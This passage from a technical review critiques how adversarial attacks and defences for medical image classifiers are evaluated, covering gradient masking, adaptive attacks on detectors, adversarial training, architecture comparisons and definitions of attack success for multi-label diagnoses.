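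They knew of no earlier case of gradient masking in models without a defence. The finding matters for medicine because many medical evaluations also attack undefended yes-or-no classifiers of greyscale images. Masking does not always occur in such models, since PGD brought the classifiers that Finlayson and colleagues trained to 0% accuracy. It is probably more likely on easy tasks, where networks become extremely confident, than on tasks with noisy labels, such as the NIH set. The children's pneumonia set is an easy task, and Rodriguez and colleagues reported a large gap on it between a plain five-layer network and a ResNet-50. Rerunning PGD with the margin loss would be a quick way to find out how much of that gap is real.

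The check against gradient-free attacks needs some judgement. On all nine handwritten-digit classifiers that Croce and Hein tested, the gradient-free Square attack did at least as well as every gradient attack. It reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained model by Mądry and colleagues to 88.6%, compared with 90.6% for the best gradient attack. A gap of two points suggests that the gradient attack's search could be slightly better. The 12-point gap on defence D in the table above is a much stronger sign that the gradients are misleading.

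Average success rates can also hide an attack's failures. For example, a white-box attack may break 60% of images and a transfer attack 40%. If the transfer attack broke any images that the white-box attack missed, the white-box search was incomplete despite its higher success rate. The 2019 guidelines therefore recommend comparing attacks image by image.

A more direct test examines the image at which the attack stopped. Talluri's software uses a quantity called the first-order stationarity condition, which for a per-pixel budget is:

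c = ε · (sum of the absolute values of g) − (sum of δ × g)

Here g is the gradient of the loss at the final image and δ is the change made so far. The value of c is zero when every pixel with a non-zero gradient has already moved as far as it can in the direction that raises the loss. A large value means the attack stopped when it could still have raised the loss further. But c is also zero when the gradient is zero, so it would not reveal the failure in the ballot study. An evaluator should also count how many gradient entries are exactly zero at the first step, which takes one line of code.

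Some defence papers report such checks. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) reports that multi-step attacks were stronger than single-step ones, white-box attacks were stronger than black-box ones, gradient-based attacks were stronger than gradient-free ones, and unbounded attacks always succeeded. Passing these checks makes crude gradient masking unlikely, but does not prove that the attack found the worst-case images. A defence with an unusual mechanism still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack designed for it.

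### Weak rivals in attack papers

A defence looks better if the attack used to test it is weak. There is a similar incentive in papers that propose a new attack, because the new attack looks better if the older attacks it is compared with are weak. The same settings matter in both cases, so readers should apply the same checks.

Researchers can end up using a weak attack through carelessness alone. Cinà and colleagues note that public libraries often contain reimplementations of attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, and that some have bugs or are weaker than the original. Default settings can also weaken an attack. In Torchattacks, a widely used library, APGD takes 10 steps by default, against 100 in AutoAttack, and it uses the cross-entropy loss, which is less reliable. A medical paper that relied on these defaults could truthfully report using APGD, even though the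 attack had run for only a tenth of the usual steps.

The diffusion study by Pal and colleagues shows two signs of a weak attack. PGD had only a tiny effect on an undefended ResNet, and in three of the study's six comparisons it lowered the AUROC less than FGSM did, although PGD should do at least as well at the same budget. Either PGD was badly tuned or FGSM had a larger budget. Either way, the comparison doesn't show which attack is stronger.

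A fair comparison gives every attack the same perturbation budget and similar computation, and tunes the step size and loss of the older attacks as carefully as those of the new one. Whether the older attack takes one step or many can be enough to determine whether the new one looks strong. On the skin classifier that Ma and colleagues tested at a budget of 1/255, accuracy fell to 30% under one-step FGSM and 0.4% under multi-step PGD, so a new attack that left 10% would look like a large advance if it were compared only with FGSM, despite being weaker than PGD.

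## Testing defences and comparing architectures

Researchers protect medical image classifiers in three main ways. Adversarial training changes the model's weights, input cleaning changes the image before the model receives it, and detection is meant to identify altered images so that the software can reject them. For any of these, testers have to attack the whole system, including the defence. Otherwise the test only measures how well the system resists an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

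| Defence | How it works | What a fair test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The model learns from images attacked afresh during training | A stronger attack than the one used in training, and clean and attacked results from the same model |
| Input cleaning | Compression, smoothing or a denoising network removes small changes | An attack that takes the cleaning step into account |
| Detection | A second program flags images that look unusual to the model | An attack that seeks a wrong diagnosis without a flag, and a count of false alarms |

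### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. Such attacks became standard after Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven relied on a form of gradient masking, and adaptive attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Developers then began to report their own adaptive attacks, but many were weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

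Since then, researchers have usually been expected to test defences for photograph classifiers with AutoAttack first, then with an adaptive attack if the defence does anything unusual, such as adding randomness. Medical studies often still use only a short run of PGD, as several of the examples below did.

Input cleaning is a defence that is easy to misjudge. For example, software might round every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before the image reaches the three-pixel model from earlier. The original image (0.60, 0.40, 0.50) is unchanged, with a logit of 0.2. The gradient of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so PGD cannot move and the model looks robust at every ε. An adaptive attacker keeps the rounding when computing the model's output but ignores it when computing the gradient, which gives PGD a useful direction again.

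| ε | Attacked image | Logit without cleaning | Logit with cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | (0.56, 0.44, 0.46) | −0.16 | 0.2 |
| 0.06 | (0.54, 0.46, 0.44) | −0.34 | −0.7 |

At a perturbation budget of 0.04, the rounding defence works because it restores the original image exactly. At 0.06, it rounds every pixel the wrong way and increases the error. Ordinary PGD would fail at both budgets, so it would not show the evaluator where the defence stops working.

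If the cleaning step is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. There is little evidence on cleaning for medical images, but JPEG compression barely helped against the diffusion attack by Pal and colleagues.

### Can software spot an altered scan?

Ma and colleagues reported that simple detectors identified adversarial examples with an AUROC above 98% on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin photographs. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives an altered image a higher suspicion score than an unaltered one. They attacked the correctly classified test images, recorded what the classifier computed internally for each clean and altered image, and trained the detectors to tell the two apart.

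The 98% figure holds for two of their four detectors. One applied a random forest classifier to the network's late-layer features and scored at least 98.65% in every test. The other, kernel density, measures how closely an image's features resemble those of training images in the same class, and scored at least 99.29%. A detector based on distances between neighbouring images (local intrinsic dimensionality, LID) scored only 64.8% for FGSM attacks on skin photographs.

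In a further experiment, detectors trained on FGSM or PGD recognised all the other attacks with an AUROC of 100%. This result overstates how well they generalise, because the training and test sets contained the same scans, altered by different attacks.

None of these attacks was designed to avoid detection. Ma and colleagues expected that future attacks might fool both the classifier and the detector, and Yao, He and colleagues (2020) built one in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*. They explained that ordinary attacks on medical images are easy to detect because, in a two-class network, every attack step pushes the late-layer features in the same direction, so they end up far from those of real scans. Their adaptive attack is also designed to keep the altered image's features close to those of ordinary images.

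The table shows detection AUROC in per cent for PGD on a ResNet-50, without and with this second aim. The perturbation budget was about one grey level, and the chest X-rays were the children's pneumonia images.

| Detector | Retina, ordinary | Retina, adaptive | Chest, ordinary | Chest, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 99.4 | 73.4 | 100 | 82.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100 | 4.2 | 100 | 0.0 |
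| LID | 99.6 | 73.2 | 100 | 49.1 |
| Support vector machine | 99.8 | 23.1 | 100 | 5.8 |
| Neural network | 100 | 58.6 | 100 | 33.7 |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 61.9 | 35.9 | 49.2 | 26.2 |

Under the new attack, five detectors that had been perfect on chest X-rays became unreliable or worse than chance. An AUROC of 0.0 means that every altered image scored as more ordinary than every real one. A defender could therefore catch all the altered images by flagging those that score as too ordinary. The attacker could respond by aiming for a typical score instead of the most ordinary one possible. The results cover neither response. The neural-network detector's result of 33.7% also suggests that it was not trained on the new attack, since a retrained detector would be unlikely to do worse than guessing.

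The two papers are compatible. Standard attacks on medical images are easy to detect, but the same detectors give little protection against an attacker who has planned for them. A later paper on the same attack, *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023), criticises only defences that rely solely on how unusual an altered image looks. The evidence does not support a much broader criticism.

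Trying to avoid detection makes an attack less successful, at least when the attacker lacks the model's weights. Yao and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew only the architecture and had a perturbation budget of four grey levels. The attack on the retinal ResNet-50 succeeded 68.2% of the time when it also tried to avoid detection, compared with 83.2% when it did not.

An adaptive attack also has to suit the detector it tests. Yao and colleagues tried an older attack aimed specifically at the kernel density detector. On chest X-rays, it lowered that detector's AUROC to 58.2% but left the neural-network detector's at 95.6%. An evaluator who ran only this attack could truthfully claim to have tested the neural-network detector adaptively, but would greatly overrate it.

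AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise in use. If a hospital processes 500 unaltered scans a day and sets the threshold so that 10% of them raise an alarm, staff have to check 50 scans a day unnecessarily. At what appears to be the same false alarm rate, kernel density detected 98.6% of retinal images altered with ordinary PGD and 13.2% of those altered with the adaptive attack. For a fair test, evaluators should first set an acceptable false alarm rate, then count an attack as successful if the diagnosis is wrong and the detector raises no alarm.

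### Adversarial training on diagnostic models

Of the three defences, adversarial training has the best record on photographs. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested it on three published medical classifiers, along with a version that varies the budget and the number of attack steps during training. The table gives accuracy, with attacks at ε = 4/255.

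| Task | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 87.5% | 0.0% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 89.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 31.1% |
| 14 chest diseases | 86.5% | 45.0% | 81.6% | 83.9% |

The rise from 0% to 80% is limited evidence of robustness, because the attack was PGD with only four steps and the variant had used one to five steps in training. The results also omit the defended models' accuracy on unaltered images.

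The melanoma figure has a more serious problem. The test set appears to come from a 2016 skin-image competition, because most of the melanoma accuracies in the paper fit its 379 images. Of those, 304 (80.2%) are benign, so a model that always answered "benign" would exactly match the result of standard adversarial training, whatever the attack. The variant's 82.4% means only about eight more images classified correctly.

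Another result supports the same interpretation. Xu and colleagues measured how often a model changed its answer as they gradually added blur, noise, rotation and other everyday distortions. The undefended melanoma and retinopathy models changed their answers 9.5% and 12.4% of the time, compared with 0.0% for the versions defended with the variant. A very stable model would behave like this, but so would one that largely ignores the image. AUROC under attack, or simply the number of melanomas found, would distinguish the two. The chest X-ray result is also hard to interpret because about 95% of the disease labels in the NIH collection are "absent".

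More recent experiments are better designed but use similar attacks. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) compared seven training methods on X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound, training five models per method. They report that their own method, which combines adversarial training with varied image distortions, was the most robust. They tested the models with 20-step PGD and used no attack designed for a particular method. The perturbation budgets in training were 2 for X-rays, 0.15 for mammograms and 0.3 for ultrasound, apparently in grey levels. If so, saving the images as 8-bit files would round away the changes to the mammograms and ultrasound.

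### Two normalisation branches in one model

Adversarial training usually causes some loss of accuracy on unaltered images. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021) reported that dual batch normalisation, which uses separate normalisation layers for unaltered and adversarial images, prevents this loss on chest X-rays. Whether the same model was also robust depends on which set of layers it uses at inference.

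Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network so that they stay in a convenient range:

output = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the values at that point in the network, and the network learns γ and β. Dual batch normalisation keeps two sets of these four quantities. During training, unaltered images pass through a clean branch and attacked images through an adversarial branch. The two branches share all other weights.

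Han and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert, using ten-step attacks at ε = 0.005 (about 1.3 grey levels). The dual-branch model and an ordinary model did not differ significantly in AUROC on unaltered images. Six radiologists also rated maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 5. For chest X-rays, the average rating was 0.57 for the ordinary model and 2.69 for the dual-branch model.

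Hospital images arrive without labels showing whether they have been altered, so the software has to use one branch for all of them. The main text gives no result for a single branch on both clean and attacked images. According to the main text, the clean branch keeps its accuracy because adversarial training has not over-smoothed its loss surface, but an unsmoothed loss is normally what makes a model easy to attack.

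Direct evidence comes from photographs. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested each batch normalisation branch of a ResNet-18 on both clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 8/255.

| Normalisation used at test time | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean branch | 94.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial branch | 82.8% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
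| One shared set | 88.1% | 49.8% | 7.0% |

The clean branch has almost no robustness, and the adversarial branch's clean accuracy is 12 points lower. A paper that combined the clean branch's clean accuracy with the adversarial branch's robust accuracy would describe a model with 94.9% clean accuracy and 46.2% robust accuracy, which nobody could deploy. Software could try to detect altered images and send them to the adversarial branch, but the attacker would then only have to fool the detector and the clean branch, as in the attack by Yao and colleagues.

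The last row also shows that a weak attack can hide a large difference in robustness. The model with one shared set scores almost the same as the adversarial branch under ten-step PGD, but 39 points lower under AutoAttack.

The medical result could still be better than the one on photographs, because the perturbation budget was much smaller. Checking this would require testing each branch of the chest X-ray model on clean images and on images attacked with a version of AutoAttack adapted for multi-label models.

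### Are vision transformers safer?

Some researchers argue that the choice of network can itself be a defence. Most medical classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them at once. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, concluded that vision transformers are inherently more robust than convolutional networks and that AI products for pathology should use them.

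They trained both kinds of network to distinguish three types of kidney cancer on microscope slides from 897 patients, and tested them on slides from 249 patients at another hospital. The table gives AUROC under PGD.

| Network | Training | No attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Ordinary | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| ViT | Ordinary | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
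| ResNet | Adversarial | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| ViT | Adversarial | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

With ordinary training, the ViT was much more robust than the ResNet, and clean performance cannot explain the difference. After adversarial training, the ResNet beat both the adversarially trained and the ordinarily trained ViT at every attack budget. On a second task, stomach cancer, the adversarially trained ViT did better than the adversarially trained ResNet at the two larger budgets. These results support adversarial training much more clearly than they support a change of architecture. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also tried dual batch normalisation and found that it added no robustness beyond normal adversarial training.

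The budgets also limit the conclusion. On a 0-to-1 scale, ε = 0.0015 is 0.38 of a grey level, so rounding to 8 bits would erase even the largest change in the table. The only other budget reported for these attacks is 0.1, or 25.5 grey levels. Neither falls within the range of one to eight grey levels that most other studies use.

The ViT's advantage disappears at ε = 0.1, where AutoAttack's success rate was 54.9% on the ResNet and 55.8% on the ViT. AutoAttack probably broke every image that each network had originally classified correctly. It gave the same rate as Square on each undefended network, which would happen if both attacks broke all of those images and the rates were calculated over all 450 test images. If so, counting only the originally correct images would raise AutoAttack's success rates at ε = 0.0015 from 48.7% to 89% for the ResNet and from 13.3% to 24% for the ViT. The ViT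 would then have a large advantage against tiny changes and none against big ones.

Pretraining is another possible explanation, since the ViT had learned from more images. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested this with BiT, a relative of ResNet with more weights and more pretraining data. AutoAttack's reported success rate on BiT at ε = 0.0015 was 56.9%, higher than on the ResNet, so more data alone evidently does not make a network robust. This comparison still doesn't isolate architecture, because BiT and ViT differ in training as well as design. Bai, Mei and colleagues reported in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) that convolutional networks trained with the transformers' recipe could match transformers under attack on photographs. There seems to be no equivalent test on medical images.

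None of the six attacks in the pathology study was designed for transformers. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* notes that large pathology models now mostly use vision transformers and cites attacks that exploit their attention mechanism. A transformer that resists attacks developed on convolutional networks may still be vulnerable to attacks designed for transformers.

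### Are smaller networks safer?

Rodriguez and colleagues found a large gap in robustness between small and large networks. All their networks started from random weights, so pretraining cannot explain the gap. They recommend that hospitals without the means to defend a model choose the smallest one that performs well enough.

Their own experiments with adversarial training gave less clear results. The table shows the accuracy of adversarially trained networks before and after a PGD attack, with ε apparently in grey levels.

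| Images | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, ε = 10 | 94% → 82% | 88% → 74% | 85% → 73% | 90% → 61% |
| Skin, ε = 1 | 88% → 82% | 90% → 74% | 88% → 80% | 90% → 75% |
| Retinal OCT, ε = 4 | 78% → 47% | 71% → 63% | 63% → 57% | 89% → 68% |

The smallest ResNet was the most robust on chest X-rays and skin images but the least robust on OCT, where the largest was the most robust. The largest also had by far the best clean accuracy on OCT, and a model's clean accuracy is an upper limit on its accuracy under attack. The experiment did not include the plain five-layer network, which had done best without a defence.

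The results in the chest X-ray row also need the checks on attack strength described earlier. Those networks were trained against changes of 3/255, yet ResNet-8 kept 82% accuracy at more than three times that budget. The attack also targeted the class to which the model gave the lowest probability, so the accuracies on the four-class OCT task are probably too high.

Xu and colleagues found the same trend among undefended melanoma classifiers. Accuracy under four-step PGD at 4/255 was 36% for ResNet-50, 25% for ResNet-101 and 15% for ResNet-152. But VGG-19 did best, at 53%, although its standard form has more than twice as many weights as ResNet-152. If size affects robustness, depth seems a more likely cause than the number of weights, which is consistent with the result for the shallow but wide five-layer network. A stronger attack might also remove much of the difference between models,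 since the PGD attack by Ma and colleagues defeated a ResNet-50 on skin photographs almost completely at 1/255.

### A benchmark of five architectures

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025) compared five networks on 3,297 photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. They describe the result as a hierarchy of robustness led by ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. The table shows accuracy after adversarial training at 2/255, with test attacks at 4/255. The last column shows accuracy under two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

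| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack (two parts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.3% | 81.2% | 78.6% | 73.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 70.2% | 85.6% | 64.7% | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 82.7% | 66.2% | 27.9% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 46.5% | 80.8% | 46.1% | 7.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.2% | 66.4% | 19.9% | 0.2% |

Three networks scored higher under FGSM than with no attack, by up to 34 points, which should never happen with a working attack. One possible cause is that FGSM uses the correct label to choose the direction of its changes, and a network trained on attacked images may learn to infer the label from those changes.

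Training also failed for some of the networks. About 55% of the images are benign, so EfficientNet-B2's accuracy of 46.5% on unaltered images is worse than labelling every image benign. Its AUROC was 0.39, and ResNet-50's was 0.45. Neethunath and colleagues trained each of the five networks only once, with the same learning rate and number of training rounds. The ranking may therefore mostly reflect how well each network trained with those settings. It provides little evidence for or against vision transformers, because the benchmark didn't include one.

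### What a controlled comparison needs

To credit a difference in robustness to architecture, an evaluator has to rule out the other explanations that these studies left open.

| Other explanation | How to rule it out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretrain every network on the same images in the same way, or start them all from random weights |
| Training recipe | Use the same data and augmentation, and spend equal effort tuning each network's settings |
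| Clean performance | Compare networks with similar accuracy and AUROC before the attack |
| Missing defence | Repeat the comparison with adversarial training |
| Attack choice | Give every network the same budgets and computation, and add an attack suited to its design |
| Budget range | Test several budgets, including some of at least one grey level |
| Size | Vary depth and width separately |
| Chance | Train each network several times and report the spread |

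Chance affects measured robustness more than most papers allow for. Rodriguez and colleagues trained each undefended network ten times on different splits of the data. On chest X-rays at ε = 1, ResNet-8's accuracy under PGD averaged 15%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, although its clean accuracy varied by only one point. Two single runs of the same network could therefore easily differ by 10 points under attack.

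## Labels and metrics: what counts as a successful attack on a diagnosis

Two evaluators can run the same attack on the same network and report very different results because they count errors differently. Suppose a two-class model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly before an attack and 200 afterwards, and the attack corrects none of the original mistakes.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
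|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |
| Attack success rate | 600 of the 800 originally correct | 75% |
| Total error | 800 of 1,000 | 80% |
| Fooling ratio | 600 changed predictions of 1,000 | 60% |

Xu and colleagues report the fooling ratio, which Hirano and colleagues call the fooling rate. Ghamizi and colleagues call the total error the success rate. When ε is 0, the attack success rate and the fooling ratio are both zero, but the total error is already 20%.

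This matters more for worse models. A model that never learned its task can only guess, and if the classes are equally common, guessing gives a total error on unaltered images of 50% with two classes, 80% with five and 89% with nine.

### Attacking networks that never learned the task

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* tested how attacks transfer between networks, using four convolutional networks and three vision transformers on PathMNIST (nine types of tissue), DermaMNIST (seven types of skin lesion), RetinaMNIST (five grades of diabetic retinopathy) and CheXpert (14 labels for chest X-rays). It ran seven attacks at five budgets, with each network serving in turn as the surrogate for its own family, for a total of 3,500 configurations. Average white-box success was at least 99.5% against the transformers on every dataset, and between 79.6% and 99.5% against the convolutional networks.

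Two details of the method undermine these figures. All seven networks used ImageNet weights without fine-tuning, so none had learned any of the medical tasks. The study also defines success rate as the percentage of inputs that a network misclassifies after the attack, even if it misclassified them before, and reports no accuracy on unaltered images.

An ImageNet network, which has 1,000 outputs for everyday objects, can be run on medical images in two ways. If the study kept those outputs, a tissue image with the label 3 would count as correct only if the network predicted ImageNet's class 3, "tiger shark". The error without an attack would then be close to 100%. If the study fitted a new output layer with the right number of classes, that layer had random weights, so the network's predictions were random guesses. The text does not specify which method the study used, and only the code could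 settle it.

On RetinaMNIST, one of the datasets, even a trained model would have produced a high "success rate" with no attack. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* lists the dataset as retinal OCT, but *MedMNIST v2* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes it as 1,600 photographs of the retina. These images are hard to classify. In *Implementing vision transformer for classifying 2D biomedical images*, a fine-tuned transformer reached 94.6% accuracy on PathMNIST but only 57.0% on RetinaMNIST. *A Lightweight Conformer-Based Framework for Medical Image Classification* lists eight methods with accuracies between 49% and 58% on RetinaMNIST. If success is counted as in the transfer study, a model with 57% accuracy gives a 43% success rate with no attack.

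Several of the study's results look like those of networks that were mostly wrong before any attack. When transferred, six of the seven attacks had success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%, although some take a single step and others were built to transfer well. On CheXpert, transferred attacks "succeeded" 52.8% of the time against convolutional networks and 100% of the time against transformers. The study attributes this to CheXpert's multiple labels, but both types of network were tested on the same labels. A network with a random output layer tends to give almost every image the same answer, and its error rate depends on which answer that is.

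The seventh attack reached 92.3% in the black-box setting. It uses every network in a family as a surrogate and combines their gradients, so it apparently used the target's own gradients, which would make it a white-box attack.

The figures show that gradients made the attacks more effective. Under many-step white-box attacks, the networks were wrong at least 97.7% of the time, about 17 percentage points more often than under the transferred versions. But the figures cannot show how often an attack would overturn a correct diagnosis, how well attacks transfer between trained medical classifiers, or whether transformers are more fragile than convolutional networks.

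The study's main conclusion is that an attack's success is almost unrelated to how much it distorts the image. The correlations between success and three measures of distortion (SSIM, PSNR and L2 size) never exceeded 0.17 in absolute value. Success also barely changed with the budget, possibly because the network classified few of the images correctly before the attack. An image misclassified at ε = 0 counts as a success at every budget, so a set made up mostly of such images cannot show a relationship with distortion.

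Bortsova and colleagues transferred attacks between two Inception-v3 networks trained on the same chest X-rays. They give the perturbation size, ε, for pixel values scaled from −1 to 1.

| ε | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD: AUROC | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| PGD: SSIM | 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: AUROC | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
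| FGSM: SSIM | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Under PGD, AUROC falls as the image becomes less similar to the original (correlation 0.86 across the six non-zero budgets). In the pathology study by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, PGD's success rate against a trained ResNet rose from 14% to 35% to 50% as ε grew sixfold. Attack success and distortion are therefore related for trained classifiers, contrary to the claim that they are not.

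The claim holds in a weaker form, in that extra distortion adds little damage once an attack has done most of it. When FGSM's perturbation size rose from 0.04 to 0.06, SSIM fell from 0.82 to 0.67, but the attack did slightly less damage. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* is therefore right to recommend reporting distortion alongside success.

### AUROC under attack

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the images, and an example with four images shows how an attack can affect it. Patients A and B have the finding, C and D do not, and the threshold is 0.5.

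| Situation | A | B | C | D | AUROC | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| Attack on A and B only | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Attack on all four | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker attack on all four | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| All scores halved | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |

An attacker who knows the correct labels can lower the scores of the positive cases, A and B, and raise those of the negative cases, C and D, until every positive case scores below every negative one. This reduces AUROC to 0, so a value near 0.5 is not the worst case. The white-box attacks by Finlayson and colleagues reduced AUROC to 0, while the diffusion attack by Pal and colleagues on 15-disease classifiers reduced it to just below 0.5.

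If an attack makes every answer wrong, AUROC is 0, because every image with the finding scores below the threshold and every other image scores above it. But AUROC can also be 0 when some answers are right, as in the fourth row, where the model is still right about D. Something similar probably happened to the melanoma classifier that Finlayson and colleagues tested. Its AUROC fell to 0.071 under a transferred attack, but its accuracy was still 37.9%.

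Reporting only AUROC would hide the failure in the last row. Halving every score leaves their order unchanged, so AUROC stays at 1, but the model misses both patients who have the disease. A universal perturbation that lowers all scores could have this effect.

The second row fits an attacker who only wants to hide disease. For that threat model, the evaluator should calculate AUROC on attacked images with the finding and unaltered images without it.

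### Missed disease and invented disease

When a result depends on thresholds, evaluators need to set them beforehand on separate, unaltered images and keep them fixed during the attack. Choosing new thresholds on the attacked images would give the defender information that no hospital would have.

Overall accuracy is almost useless when a finding is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 radiographs show a pneumothorax, and the classifier detects 16 of them and raises 98 false alarms. Its accuracy is 89.8%. If an attack then hides all 16, accuracy drops only to 88.2%, although the classifier no longer detects any cases.

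The remedy is to report two rates for each finding: the share of correctly detected cases that the attack causes the classifier to miss, and the share of correctly cleared images in which the attack causes it to report the finding. In the example, the first rate is 100%.

Missed diseases and false findings do different harm. A chest physician whom Tsai and colleagues interviewed said that doctors worry only about changes from disease to normal, because a false finding usually leads to more tests, which would correct it. This is reasonable if the attacker wants to harm patients, but it doesn't fit billing fraud, where the invented disease earns the money and the patient may have an unnecessary operation. Evaluators can combine the two kinds of error by weighting them. If a missed pneumothorax counts ten times as much as an invented one, an attack that causes 10 misses (100 points) is worse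 than one that causes 60 false findings (60 points). Nobody can derive the weights from the data, so evaluators should choose them with clinicians before the attack and publish the unweighted counts too.

The definition of success can also affect which kind of harm an attack appears to do. Tsai and colleagues counted any change in an image's set of labels as a success, and their search stopped once it had found enough successful images. For an image with one disease, the quickest way to change the labels is often to push that disease's score below the threshold, which leaves the image labeled "normal". So on the NIH images, they found diseased-to-normal changes easier than the reverse. They found the opposite on skin images, where lowering one class's score has to raise another's.

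They also report that normal chest X-rays were the easiest to attack. But they had removed every normal image from the training set to stop the network from classifying everything as normal. A network trained only on diseased chests can't be expected to be confident about healthy ones.

### When an image can have several findings

A radiograph shows fluid around the lung (effusion) and atelectasis but no nodule, and the model gets all three right. After an attack, it misses the effusion but still gets the other two right. Whether the attack succeeded depends on how the evaluation defines success.

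| What counts as success | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Any finding changes | Success |
| One chosen finding changes: effusion | Success |
| One chosen finding changes: atelectasis | Failure |
| The model misses every disease present | Failure |
| The model gives exactly the answer the attacker chose: no findings | Failure |
| Number of wrong labels | 1 of 3 |

Tsai and colleagues used the loosest of these definitions, and Pal and colleagues required the model to miss every disease. *JMA* (2024) introduced an attack that aims for a chosen combination of labels. It counts only an exact match as a success, and also reports the average share of labels that the attack changed. It picks the target combinations at random and notes that some may not be valid. For example, an attacker would gain little from a radiograph labelled both "pneumonia" and "no abnormality".

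The last row follows *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers* (2020), which defines a model's attackability on an image as the largest number of labels an attacker can flip within the budget:

C* = max over ‖r‖ ≤ μ of Σⱼ I(yⱼ ≠ sign(hⱼ(x + r)))

Here r is the change, μ the budget, yⱼ the correct answer for finding j (+1 or −1) and hⱼ the model's score for it. The function I is 1 if its condition is true and 0 if not. *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (2021) averages the formula's value over all the data. The formula has the same weakness as total error because it counts every wrong label, including those that were wrong before the attack. It also treats all findings alike, so inventing two harmless findings counts for more than hiding one collapsed lung.

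Even "originally correct" is hard to define for a multi-label model. If a classifier is right about each of 14 findings 95% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all 14 right on only 49% of images. For this reason, *JMA* attacked randomly chosen images in its complex multi-label tests, but only correctly classified ones in its single-label tests. Restricting the test to perfectly classified radiographs would discard about half of them and probably keep mostly the easy ones. Counting each finding separately avoids discarding whole images, because an image can contribute to the result for effusion even if the model was wrong about the nodule.

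The right definition of success depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A fraudster who needs one billable diagnosis succeeds by changing one chosen finding, while a saboteur who wants patients sent home untreated succeeds if the classifier misses every disease. Counting a change to any finding as a success suits a worst-case safety test.

### Uncertain and disputed labels

CheXpert gives each finding one of three labels: present, absent or uncertain. The uncertain label usually reflects cautious wording in one radiologist's report, although Ghamizi and colleagues describe it as a sign that experts disagree. The evaluator has to decide how to score these images. If effusion is present in 10 of 100 radiographs, uncertain in 10 and absent in 80, and the model predicts "absent" for all of them under attack, its robust accuracy is 80% when uncertain counts as present, 90% when it counts as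 absent, and 89% when those images are excluded. The clearest course is to use only the definite labels for the main result and report the other two figures as a range.

Definite labels can be wrong too. Ghamizi and colleagues cite an old study in which radiologists misread 32% of abnormal chest X-rays, but only 3% to 4% of all the X-rays they read in a day, most of which were normal. (The denominator matters for doctors as well.)

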